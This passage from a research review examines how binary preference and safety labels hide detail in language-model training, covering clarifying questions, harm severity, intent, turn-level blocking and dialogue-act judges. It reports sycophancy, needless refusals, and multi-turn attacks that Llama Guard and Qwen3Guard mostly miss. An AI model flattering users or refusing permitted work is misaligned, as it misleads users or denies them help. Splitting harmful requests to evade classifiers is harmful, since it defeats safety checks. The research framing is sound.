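Imitation alone can change a model's conversation a great deal. In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five sizes of the Pythia model on conversations, without any preference training. GPT-4's rating of how well the largest model recognised the user's intention rose from 1.8 to 7.6, and its rating for turn-taking rose from 1.8 to 7.3. Groundedness fell, but it measures overlap with background text in the prompt, not mutual understanding. The study didn't count questions. Its scores also can't show which conversational skills improved, because GPT-4's four ratings had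 correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 with one another and may mostly reflect one overall impression.

### Whether newer models ask more

Some newer models ask often, but rates vary widely. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), models worked on tasks with missing details and had a tool for consulting the user. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In coding, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) finds that nearly all models tested asked fewer questions than the task required. Letting models reason before replying could improve their code but did not make them ask more questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked relatively often, but many of its questions missed the main ambiguities.

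Failure to notice an ambiguity explains only some of this. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on factual questions with more than one reading, such as "Who was the president?" When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most models said yes 60–80% of the time. When given the question to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Many models also called clear questions ambiguous, so the 60–80% figure overstates how well they recognised ambiguity. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers, but their experiment doesn't test this.

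Models perform measurably worse when they answer too early. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. Across 15 models, scores fell by an average of 39% compared with giving the whole instruction at once. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models given the same pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original score. The models' best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, offered a full solution, and then kept relying on it after new information arrived. Since the simulated user supplied the remaining pieces whether or not the model asked, the experiment measures the harm of answering too early better than the harm of not asking questions.

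Newer models have the same problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models and found that scores dropped, on a scale from 0 to 1, by between 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.22 for Qwen3-14B. They then replaced the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.03 on average, because they rose by 0.22 on tasks that call software functions but fell by 0.13 on coding. A model's premature replies therefore do harm on some tasks but contain useful work on others.

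The simulated user may account for part of the drop. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) notes that this user never corrects a wrong assumption, and recovers much of the lost performance by rewriting the user's input to make the intention clear. Scores also fell in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses threads of real patients' questions. GPT-5 averaged 75 on the first question and 59 two turns later, although the later questions may simply be harder.

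### Separating the possible causes

A model may ask too few questions because of the examples it imitates, the raters' tastes, the practice of judging one reply at a time, or the lack of detail in the labels. The tests of newer models can't distinguish these causes because they don't compare the same model under different training.

The 2023 experiment with Mistral tested imitation and preference training as separate stages, and it suggests that preference training causes the loss of questions, checks and acknowledgements. But the two stages used different data, so the data may explain the difference. A better control would train one copy of the model to imitate only the preferred replies and another copy on the full comparisons. If both lost the same acts, the content of the preferred replies would be enough to explain the loss.

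Impatient human raters can't be the whole explanation. Agreement with people fell in the Llama models, which learned from human feedback, but also after training on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from an AI judge. That judge may share human tastes, however. To isolate the effect of taste, researchers could have pharmacists and lay raters judge the same pairs of replies.

Wu and colleagues directly tested the effect of when replies are judged. They trained models using the same scores for task success, efficiency and engagement, applied either to the immediate reply or after one to three simulated turns. Scoring after simulated turns produced better documents and more interactive conversations. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, their final model asked for clarification 53% of the time, compared with 16% before training. It also asked for clarification more often when questions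 were clear, 28% of the time compared with 10%.

Zhang and colleagues show that coarse labels can teach a model to ask clarifying questions. Their simulated users chose between two candidate replies only after answering the model's clarifying question and seeing its next reply. The training signal was still only this choice. Training on these labels raised the rate at which a Llama 2 model asked questions from 12% of cases to 56%. Its decisions about when to ask matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, only slightly more often than random decisions at the same rate, which matched 52.1% of the time.

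They also ranked the same clarifying questions with a reward model trained on 3.8 million ordinary, single-turn preferences. The labels that used later turns led to final answers that scored 4 to 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than the reward model's rankings did. The two methods differ in more than timing, since the simulated users knew the correct answers and the reward model didn't.

One bit per comparison is therefore enough to encourage questions if the rater has seen what the questions lead to. These studies don't show whether more detail would help a rater who hasn't seen this, because none of them varied the detail of the label while keeping everything else fixed. Such a test would have one group of raters compare the same pairs, with half of them also marking whether each reply left out a question it needed. The extra mark would help with raters who notice the omission in reply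 B but prefer that reply anyway. It wouldn't help with raters who never notice the omission, because they would leave the box blank.

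## What a safe-or-unsafe label leaves out

Like a preference label, a binary safety label merges cases that differ in important ways. Each row of the table below shows two invented cases that would get the same label.

| Missing detail | Two cases with the same label |
|---|---|
| Type of harm | Unsafe: a reply gives out a neighbour's phone number, or recommends twice the right dose of cough syrup. |
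| Severity | Unsafe: a reply recommends eating rice that is slightly too old, or a wild mushroom seen only in a blurry photo. |
| User's intent | Unsafe: a user wants a colleague's home address to send flowers, or to turn up uninvited. |
| Reason for the judgement | Unsafe: a reply about a fever medicine gives too high a dose, or leaves out a warning. |
| Turn at fault | Unsafe: the assistant makes its mistake in the first reply, or in the fifth. |
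| Need for a refusal | Safe: an assistant explains how to store batteries, or declines to discuss them. |

Classifiers such as Llama Guard also record the type of harm for unsafe items, but rarely the rest.

### Type and severity of harm

Models with similar overall rates of unsafe replies can fail in different areas. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, tested 11 models on DiagSafe, a benchmark of 3,489 English and Chinese prompts covering 84 types of harm. Three of the models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M3) had overall unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9%. But on suicide and self-harm, DeepSeek's rate was 20.1% and Kimi's was 13.0%. On radiological and nuclear topics, the three models' rates ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. That category contains only one type of harm, and the benchmark averages about 42 prompts per type, so a handful of prompts may account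 for the gap.

Severity is harder to label because it is a matter of degree. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) took safe spoken dialogues and used GPT-4o to rewrite one turn to contain a chosen type of harm at one of five severity levels. Five raters then judged 60 safe dialogues and 100 altered ones. Their agreement (kappa) with the intended labels was 0.84 for safe versus unsafe. Among dialogues that were intended to be unsafe and that the rater also judged unsafe, kappa was 0.65 for the type of harm and 0.58 for severity.

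People may still be able to rate severity consistently. The intended level is the one the researchers requested from GPT-4o, so agreement also falls when GPT-4o produces a different level. The raters agreed better with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.92 for severity and 0.85 for the binary label. The severity figure is higher partly because the scale counts safe dialogues as 0 and treats near misses as small errors. That seems reasonable for moderation, where confusing levels 3 and 4 matters less than labeling a serious threat safe.

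Severity ratings also show how serious each mistake is. The raters missed 10% of the mildest unsafe dialogues and none at the three highest levels. With binary labels alone, a missed threat would count the same as a missed mild insult.

Classifiers can also learn to distinguish types and severities of harm. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calling the Bluff*, trained one to sort dialogues into five types of harm and five severity levels, from normal to critical. On 9,000 test dialogues, a version built on a small language model had an average F1 of 0.93 across harm types and chose the right severity level 82% of the time.

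### The user's intent

Whether a request is harmful often depends on what the user is trying to do. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) describes a dataset called AIMS, for which annotators gave each prompt a harm label and wrote one sentence about the user's apparent goal. In one prompt, the user asks the model to play a sharpshooter in a dystopian future and explain how to hit targets. The annotator wrote that the user wanted to improve their aim in a video game and marked the prompt completely safe.

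The researchers chose hard prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. They trained three classifiers on part of the dataset and kept prompts from the rest that the classifiers, on average, gave a 35–65% chance of being harmful. Six university students annotated 1,275 of these. The new binary label differed from the original for 27.5% of prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The rate for WildGuardMix as a whole would probably be lower, because the researchers left out the easy prompts.

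A changed label also doesn't always mean that the original was wrong. The students' binary labels agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55. If about half the prompts are harmful, two students would disagree on roughly 22% of all prompts, which isn't far below 27.5%.

Ferrao and colleagues tested the new labels by having a large model write explanations for them and training a smaller model on those explanations. Replacing only the labels raised the smaller model's mean F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the annotators' sentences about intent raised it to 0.822. The paper gives margins of error of about 0.012 for similar scores, so either gain alone could be partly due to chance.

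Other experiments in the paper give better evidence that intent helps. The researchers trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write only the harm label and another to write the intent first. The label-only version had an average F1 score of 0.668 on two held-out datasets, and the intent-first version averaged 0.750. In a later experiment with reinforcement learning, every version had to write an intent, but only one received a reward for matching the annotator's. The reward raised average F1 across five benchmarks from 0.818 to 0.836.

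A classifier can identify a user's intent correctly and still give the wrong label. In a few cases, two of the trained classifiers described the intent in almost the same words but gave opposite labels. Ferrao and colleagues attribute this to alarming keywords, which swayed the weaker classifier even after it had correctly described a harmless intent.

### The reason for the judgement

If an annotator marked reply B in the pharmacy example unsafe, a developer couldn't tell from the label whether the dose was wrong or a question was missing. DiagSafe addresses this by giving each prompt its own rubric, with an average of 4.5 yes-or-no questions about specific harms. Each question has exemptions for acceptable content, such as general explanations. A judge model answers the questions, records its evidence, and marks the reply unsafe if any harm applies without an exemption. The verdict is still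 binary, but the record shows which harm led to it.

The rubrics also made the verdicts more accurate. Li and colleagues had three experts label 236 replies and compared three ways of instructing a judge model. With the simplest prompt, the judge had to say whether the reply was harmful, answering only "safe" or "unsafe". The second prompt added the written policy for the relevant type of harm but still allowed only a one-word answer. The third was the rubric. The table gives each judge's agreement with the majority of the experts.

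| Judge model | Simple prompt | With written policy | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

General policy text made little difference, so the gain comes either from criteria written for the specific prompt or from making the judge work through them. The comparison can't separate these two causes, because only the rubric prompt let the judge set out evidence. A fairer baseline would let the judge explain its reasoning without a rubric. Hy3 also wrote the rubrics, which may have helped it as a judge, but the other two models gained 5 and 9 percentage points from rubrics they hadn't written.

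Classifiers trained only on final labels may learn the wrong reasons for those labels. For example, Yu and colleagues note that the phrase "selling personal information" could appear in a report condemning the practice or in an offer to take part. Their classifier therefore learns to identify the topic and mark the relevant words before it predicts severity and type.

### How merging categories changes a ranking

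Merging categories can also change which model looks best. *BenSyc* (Noshin, Dip and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, or excessive agreement with a user, in 1,078 post-comment pairs from Bengali Reddit communities. Each comment has a binary label, sycophantic or not, and one of five finer labels: invalidation, neutral, support, validation or escalation.

Suppose someone writes that a friend forgot their birthday. The reply "That must have hurt" is support. "You're right, she doesn't value you" is validation, because it endorses the person's interpretation. "Forget hers too" is escalation. All three count as sycophantic under the binary label, although the first is ordinary kindness.

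Noshin and colleagues had 15 models classify the comments under both schemes. Gemma4-31B came first on the five-way labels, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores across categories) of 61.7 out of 100, but 11th on the binary labels, with 51.2. Llama3.3-70B came first on the binary labels and fourth on the five-way ones.

Gemma's binary rank is low mostly because it applied the sycophancy label more narrowly than the annotators did. It flagged only 22.6% of the sycophantic comments, but 85.7% of its flags were correct. It may not have counted sympathy as sycophancy. Gemma tied with Llama for first place on another measure in the same table, the correlation between predicted and true binary labels. So the change in rank doesn't show that Gemma was bad at telling the comments apart, because a binary score can depend heavily on whether the model and the annotators put the boundary in the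 same place.

The researchers also had models write their own replies to the posts. They counted 92.5% of Llama3.3-70B's replies as sycophantic and 85.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's. But Llama's were mostly validation, while Qwen's included proportionally more support. A developer who wanted a kind assistant that didn't endorse every grievance would need the finer labels to choose between the two models.

### How turn labels become a conversation label

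Annotators or classifiers often judge each turn separately, and developers then combine the results. A common rule is that a conversation is unsafe if any turn is unsafe. If yₜ is 1 when turn t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, the label for a conversation of T turns is

Y = max(y₁, …, y_T).

Labeling a conversation unsafe if any turn is unsafe discards the number and position of the unsafe turns. In a five-turn conversation, 31 patterns of turn labels give the result "unsafe". The rule also increases false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of safe turns, independently of one another, the rule will mislabel about 18% of safe ten-turn conversations as unsafe.

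The rule can also miss harm that appears only across turns. Suppose a parent asks the pharmacy assistant for the dose of a fever medicine and, a few turns later, the dose of a cold remedy, and gets a correct answer each time. Both products contain the same ingredient, and the two doses together are too much for the child. If the judge considers each exchange alone, every yₜ is 0 and the conversation passes.

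Giving the judge the earlier turns can help. One of the judges in the DiagSafe study uses the "any turn" rule but receives the dialogue up to the turn it is judging, so it could in principle detect the repeated ingredient. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which context changed 38.3% of human judgements. But a classifier trained to detect violations in single replies may not use that context well.

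*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on conversations in which someone gathers information for a harmful purpose through requests that each look innocent. It defines the turn at fault as the first one where the assistant's reply, if delivered, would give the user enough information to cause harm. This depends on the replies as well as the requests, since the same requests may be harmless if the assistant answers only in general terms.

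The researchers used a model to generate 8,000 harmful conversations in two technical fields, along with 8,000 harmless ones on similar subjects. Even with the full history, the existing safety classifier Llama Guard missed 99.8% of the harmful conversations, and another, Qwen3Guard, missed 78.8%. The researchers then trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, in four ways to decide whether to pass or block each reply. The fourth version, TurnGate, started from the third and added reinforcement learning that rewarded blocking at the right turn.

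| Training | Harmless conversations passed | Harmful ones missed | Blocked too early | Blocked at the right turn | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation labels | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 0.568 |
| Turn labels, equal weight | 93.0% | 73.8% | 9.8% | 16.3% | 0.361 |
| Turn labels, reweighted | 84.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 0.610 |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 0.699 |

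The overall score combines the share of harmless conversations a model allows with credit for stopping harmful ones, including partial credit for stopping them too early. The model trained on conversation labels caught most harmful conversations, but it usually stopped them too early and blocked 39% of the harmless ones. We would expect this if it had learned which conversations end badly but not when they become dangerous.

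Shen and colleagues' results contradict their claim that conversation labels always did worse than turn labels. Turn labels beat conversation labels only when training gave more weight to the decisions that mattered most. With equal weights, turn labels gave the lowest score of the four, probably because almost every turn should pass and the model learned to pass nearly everything. TurnGate also did less well on unfamiliar subjects. It scored 0.54 or 0.58 when trained on one field and tested on the other, while versions trained on the field being tested scored 0.75 or 0.80.

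### Whether a refusal was needed

Needless refusals look good in statistics that count only unsafe replies. DiagSafe therefore scores usefulness separately, from 0 to 3. GPT-OSS-120B had low unsafe rates in every broad category of harm, but its usefulness scores were mostly below 1.5, partly because it often refused outright. Qwen3.6-27B had unsafe rates mostly below 15% and usefulness scores above 2.

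OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why the company replaced this approach for GPT-5. An earlier model, o3, had learned to base its responses more on the request than on the effect of its answer. It fully answered a risky technical question in neutral wording but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

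Many requests also have a safe partial answer. If a traveller asks how pickpockets work, an assistant can describe common tricks and how to guard against them without teaching the traveller to steal. A model that can only comply fully or refuse will give either too much detail or none.

The new method, called safe-completions, judges the output. Developers first train the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is

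r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has s = 0, and a minor one falls in between. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and well-explained refusals.

Suppose a detailed guide to picking pockets scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. Multiplying the two scores gives a reward of 0.18. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.10, and an overview with precautions that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.60. The simple safety reward that the Qwen Team tried would have given both the refusal and the overview a 1.

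Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new model, trained with safe-completions, gave safer replies to prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe replies to the rest, apart from a small decline on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, the new model's were more helpful by more than one point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers looked at 2,000 prompts and rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the old model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%.

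The reviewers originally rated safety on a four-point scale, and those ratings show a bigger change than the binary version does. Clearly unsafe replies fell by a third. This is good evidence that the new training worked, but it doesn't show which part was responsible, because OpenAI changed the example responses, the graded safety score and the helpfulness reward at the same time.

OpenAI's move away from intent does not necessarily conflict with the results from AIMS. A classifier that screens requests has little besides intent to judge, because there is no reply yet, whereas a developer training the assistant can judge what it wrote. OpenAI also still uses intent in clear cases. If a user states a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would otherwise provide. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more conservative method, which keeps the existing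 boundary for refusals but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to them.

### The case for two values

Binary labels are quick to produce. For AIMS, the median time to write an intent and choose a harm label was 57 seconds per prompt, and a simple safe/unsafe choice would presumably take less. A DiagSafe rubric averages about 4,000 characters, and a person or model has to write one for every prompt. Binary labels also match the two possible actions of a safety filter, delivering a reply or blocking it.

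People can agree very well on safe-or-unsafe labels. The three experts who labelled replies for DiagSafe were unanimous on 97.9% of them, although they had only the general policy and not the rubrics. But agreement depends on the material, and it was much lower for the borderline prompts in AIMS.

The AIMS annotators labelled each prompt completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. When they disagreed, they usually chose neighbouring labels, so Ferrao and colleagues merged the four into safe and harmful for training. This removed disagreements about certainty but not those about whether a prompt was safe or harmful. The classifier also learned from doubtful prompts as if they were clear-cut. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest training methods that would preserve the uncertainty.

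Disagreement among raters about exact severity is a weak reason to discard severity ratings, because merging levels can't add information (the data-processing inequality). If a rater hesitates between levels 3 and 4, either rating still records that the reply is unsafe. Developers can convert severity ratings to a safe-or-unsafe label when they need one, using a stricter threshold for a children's tutor than for a pharmacists' reference tool.

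A better argument for collecting only two values is that binary labels cost less than detailed ones. The same budget therefore covers more examples, and a classifier might learn more from the extra examples than from extra detail on fewer of them. To test this, researchers would have to train classifiers on binary and detailed datasets that cost the same to collect.

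## Using dialogue acts to find what a preference label missed

Developers who already have a preference dataset can get more detail from it without hiring new raters. The dataset contains each conversation and both candidate replies, so an annotator or a language model can go back and label the dialogue acts. The method has four steps:

1. Label the acts in each turn of the conversation.
2. Label the acts in the two candidate replies.
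3. List the acts that only one of the replies performs.
4. Check, across many pairs, whether raters' choices follow that difference.

In the pharmacy example, the parent requests a dose, reply A asks a question, and reply B sympathises and then answers. Comparing these dialogue acts shows that the rater chose an answer over a question, which the label left out. It doesn't show whether the rater wanted the answer or liked the sympathy.

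The comparison also can't reveal what both replies omit. Neither reply asks about other medicines, so that question isn't in the list of differences. To notice the omission, an analyst has to know what a safe reply would have asked.

### Judging replies by acts and by maxims

*AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) automated much of this method. It measured how often GPT-4o could pick the reply recorded as preferred from the two that ended each conversation. All the conversations had at least four user messages. They came from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data, from WildFeedback, which draws on real users' chats, and from Nectar, excluding its duplicates of Anthropic's conversations.

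The dialogue-act judge is a prompt that defines functions from the ISO scheme, such as Answer, Suggest and Apology. GPT-4o labels every turn and both replies, then picks the better reply and explains its choice. The earlier turns matter because users' acts changed from one message to the next about 73% of the time, and a reply that suits a question may not suit a thank-you.

A second judge uses conversational maxims, which the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975 to describe how people cooperate in conversation. The rules below follow the summary in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), and the example violations from the pharmacy are invented.

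| Maxim | Rule | A reply that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more. | It gives a dose but not how often to repeat it. |
| Quality | Don't say what you believe is false or have too little evidence for. | It promises that the fever will be gone in an hour. |
| Relation | Be relevant. | It recommends a sunscreen. |
| Manner | Be clear and orderly. | It says "give 5", without a unit. |

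Ramnath and colleagues use twelve rules, which split some of Grice's maxims and add Benevolence (avoid rudeness and harm) and Transparency (be open about what you know and can do). GPT-4o records, for each rule, whether one reply does better, both comply or neither does, and then picks an overall winner. This judge could in principle mark reply B down. One of the Transparency rules requires a reply to make clear any limits in its evidence or context, and B doesn't mention that its dose assumes the child has had no other medicine.

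### The two-vote rule and the juries

Language models tend to favour whichever reply they read first. To counter this position bias, Ramnath and colleagues showed the judge every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and counted it as right only if it picked the preferred reply both times. A judge that always picked the first reply would score 0%, and one that picked at random each time would score 25%.

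They also combined the judges into "juries" that use one judge at a time. If the dialogue-act judge's two votes agree, the jury takes that verdict. If they disagree, it uses the maxim judge, and if that judge's votes also disagree, it can use a third judge, either GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt or a reward model. A reward model scores each reply separately, so it has no position bias and almost never ties.

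### How often preferred and rejected replies differ

GPT-4o labelled the preferred and rejected replies as performing different acts in 77% of the Anthropic test cases, 59% of the Nectar cases and 36% of the WildFeedback cases. Any difference counts, even a "thanks" added to an otherwise identical answer. If we compare only the broad dimensions, such as task or social obligations, the figures fall to 37%, 27% and 17%.

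Labelling noise accounts for some of these differences. When GPT-4o labelled the same turns again for the second vote, it changed the functions of 29% of turns in the Anthropic test set and 25% in WildFeedback. The WildFeedback figure of 36% is not much higher than that 25%. The percentages also don't show which acts raters favoured, and a developer would need to know that to correct a bias against questions.

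The results for maxims look stronger, but they may be inflated. The preferred reply satisfied more maxims in 75% of the Anthropic test cases, so a judge that simply counted maxims would beat every judge and reward model in the study. Yet the maxim judge picked the preferred reply in only 49.8% of cases under the two-vote rule. The act labels in this analysis come only from the first of the two orderings. If the maxim counts do too, and the preferred reply usually came first, position bias could have raised its count.

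### Whether acts help to predict preferences

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method picked the preferred reply. The reward model is INF-ORM, which performed best on most of the datasets among the three the researchers tested.

| Method | Anthropic test | Anthropic training | Nectar | WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4o judge | 55.7 | 57.6 | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Dialogue acts | 59.8 | 60.2 | 76.9 | 72.7 |
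| Maxims | 49.8 | 50.9 | 69.9 | 62.2 |
| Acts, then maxims | 62.6 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 76.9 |
| Acts, maxims, then reward model | 67.0 | 68.7 | 83.1 | 84.2 |
| Reward model alone | 68.7 | 67.4 | 77.7 | 84.1 |

Dialogue acts raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the Anthropic test set by about 4 percentage points, or only 19 of 460 conversations. When the researchers ran the dialogue-act judge again, it scored 58%. The 2.6-point gain on the training set is more reliable because that set has 8,210 conversations.

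Adding dialogue acts didn't always improve accuracy. They lowered it on WildFeedback, where the two replies' acts differed least often, and lowered it slightly on Nectar conversations with at least seven user messages. On the Anthropic test set, they made almost no difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (59.3% without acts, 59.8% with them) and reduced Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 54.8% to 51.1%. Ramnath and colleagues note that neither acts nor maxims can separate replies well when a whole conversation is about something like debugging code.

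Much of the juries' apparent gain comes from the way the study scores ties. On the Anthropic test set, the dialogue-act judge was right in 59.8% of cases, wrong in 24.3% and tied in 15.9%. Consulting the maxims settled ties correctly in only 2.8% of cases and wrongly in 4.0%. The reward model then got about half of the remaining ties right. If every tie had been settled by a coin toss instead, the dialogue-act judge alone would have scored about 68% on average, slightly more than the full jury.

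Maxims did better as tie-breakers on other datasets, where they were right about two thirds of the time on WildFeedback and 57% of the time on the Anthropic training set, so they seem to carry some information that the dialogue acts don't. The paper doesn't report how often the plain judge tied, so we can't tell how much of the dialogue-act judge's advantage over it comes from tying less often.

Sometimes a tie is the correct judgment. In one Anthropic pair, the candidates were "You're welcome!" and "Of course. My pleasure." The dataset has no label for a tie, so one response had to be marked as preferred. Comparing dialogue acts can also help developers find pairs like this, whose labels are probably close to random.

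The dialogue-act judge may also have benefited from writing before it answered, since it labelled the whole conversation first while the plain judge answered at once. The maxim judge wrote out its ratings first too but did worse, so extra writing isn't enough by itself. A good control would have GPT-4o summarise each turn without naming any acts.

Ramnath and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's act labels for 194 turns from 30 conversations and judged 84% of them correct. The most common mistake was omitting a function. If labeling errors in the two replies were independent, both replies would be labeled correctly in about 71% of pairs. Newer models have replaced all three language models in the study. They may label acts more accurately, but they may also gain less from the prompt, because many of them already reason before they answer.

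Accuracy in this study also measures only agreement with the recorded preferences, so a judge that picked reply B in the pharmacy example would count as correct. To find what raters undervalue, developers could take a judge that is good at spotting useful questions and have a pharmacist or another expert review the cases where it disagrees with the raters.

### From a difference to a cause

Preferred and rejected replies usually differ in several ways at once. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that the two groups in a preference dataset overlap heavily in length and in similarity of meaning. Preferred replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72–73% of each group were refusals. The paper concludes that a combination of features drives preferences, and dialogue acts could be one of those features.

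A difference in acts can predict preferences without affecting them. Suppose raters care only about warmth. They choose the warmer reply, and pick at random if both are warm or both are curt. If 80% of answers are warm but only 30% of questions are, they will prefer an answer to a question 75% of the time. An analyst who looked only at acts would conclude that these raters dislike questions.

*RATE* (2024), a study of reward models, defines the effect of an attribute as the expected change in reward when that attribute changes and the rest of the reply stays the same. Developers could apply this idea to human raters by writing four replies to the parent: a warm and a curt version of a reply that asks a question, and a warm and a curt version of one that gives a dose. Comparing the warm question with the warm dose would test the effect of the dialogue act, and comparing the two dose replies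 would test the effect of warmth. Changing only one attribute is hard, though, because a question and a dose will also differ in length and content.

The choice of labels can also hide the cause of a preference. The list in the AMULET prompt includes greetings, thanks and apologies but has no function for sympathy. An annotator who followed the list strictly would record B's answer but might leave out its warmth.

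### The right act with the wrong content

A reply that states the correct dose and one that states a dose ten times too high can have the same dialogue act labels, so someone has to check the value to find the error.

An AMULET example shows how a dialogue-act judge can overvalue a reply's form. A user has found a baby bird, the assistant has promised a link to an animal rescue centre, and the user asks what to do now. One candidate reply tells the user to look out of the window and describe what they see, and the other tells them to open the link. Two judges, both GPT-4o, compared the replies. The dialogue-act judge chose the first because it gives an instruction and asks a question, which keeps the user engaged. The maxim judge chose the second because it at least relates to the earlier conversation.

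Maxims don't solve the problem of factual accuracy either. *Not What, But How* (2026), which also uses a model to check replies against Grice's maxims, warns that the maxims do not assess whether a reply is factually correct. In another AMULET example, a user asks what water temperature to use for washing clothes, and one reply claims that hot water causes less shrinkage. Hot water usually causes more, but the maxim judge rated that reply better on Quality, the rule about truth. The other reply recommended a temperature outside the range it had just given, so the judge may still have picked the better of two bad answers.

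### Comparing conversations by their acts

Researchers have also used dialogue acts to score whole conversations without a preference label. In *FlowEval*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) labelled each segment of an utterance separately and merged the ISO scheme's 56 functions into 11, which removes detail but makes labels easier to apply. Inter-annotator kappa was 0.75 on one dataset and 0.79 on another.

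To score a new conversation, FlowEval searches a collection of human conversations for ones with similar acts or content. It combines two measures of similarity, one for the sequence of acts and one for the words, and uses the score of the closest match. On three datasets of conversations between people and chatbots, FlowEval's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.30, 0.25 and 0.09. The first was the highest of any method tested, but on the other two datasets the best earlier methods reached 0.46 and 0.15. Adding FlowEval to those methods raised their correlations by only about 0.004 and 0.011.

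This kind of score measures how typical a conversation is. If most people in the collection answer questions about medicine straight away, a chatbot that first asks whether the user takes another medicine will look unusual and may score lower.

### Agreement with and without checking

Dialogue acts can be more useful when researchers combine them with another kind of annotation. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) does this for the HCRC Map Task, 128 recorded dialogues in which one person describes a route on a map to a partner whose map is slightly different. The recordings already had dialogue-act labels, and a separate project had used GPT-5 to record which landmark each person had in mind at each of 13,077 mentions.

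Zhu and colleagues looked for mentions where both people meant the same landmark but one had changed their interpretation since the previous mention. They called the agreement negotiated if someone had checked, asked or clarified something within three utterances. Otherwise they called it accommodated, meaning that one person had silently switched. A label that recorded only agreement would be the same in both cases.

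Silent accommodation was rare, with only 15 cases in all the dialogues. Most changes of interpretation came with some checking. This was clearest for landmarks that appeared twice on one map and once on the other, where 11.9% of agreed mentions were negotiated and 1.1% accommodated. The true number may be higher than 15, because a question within three utterances could have been about something else.

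Even negotiated agreement didn't always last. For these duplicated landmarks, 39% of mention sequences went from agreement back to uncertainty or misunderstanding, compared with 10% for landmarks that were the same on both maps. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to new mentions that bring back the original ambiguity. So an assistant that has checked which of two similar medicines a parent means may need to check again when the parent later says "the syrup".

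In a second set of dialogues, pairs of people who each saw a different view of a pattern of dots had to agree on one dot. The number of questions they asked didn't predict whether they succeeded, and failed conversations were longer and contained more hedging. Rewarding an assistant for every question would therefore be a poor way to teach it to reach agreement, because questions that resolve an ambiguity would get the same reward as questions that don't.

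Some misunderstandings don't show up in the dialogue acts. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some code. The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, but the lead meant an older system. The acts are an instruction and an acceptance, as they would be if the two had understood each other. The same could happen if a pharmacy assistant recommended "one spoonful" and the parent thanked it and reached for a tablespoon.

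Liu and colleagues look for such cases by generating multiple-choice questions about what was agreed and having each participant answer separately. In 18 real meetings, their trained model found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed they hadn't voiced. On synthetic dialogues with known disagreements, their model had an F1 score of 51.8%, compared with 49.5% for the best untrained model, GPT-5.4. Asking people what they understood seems a better way to find these disagreements than labelling the transcript more finely, since both speakers' words look like agreement.

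### The same stance in different contexts

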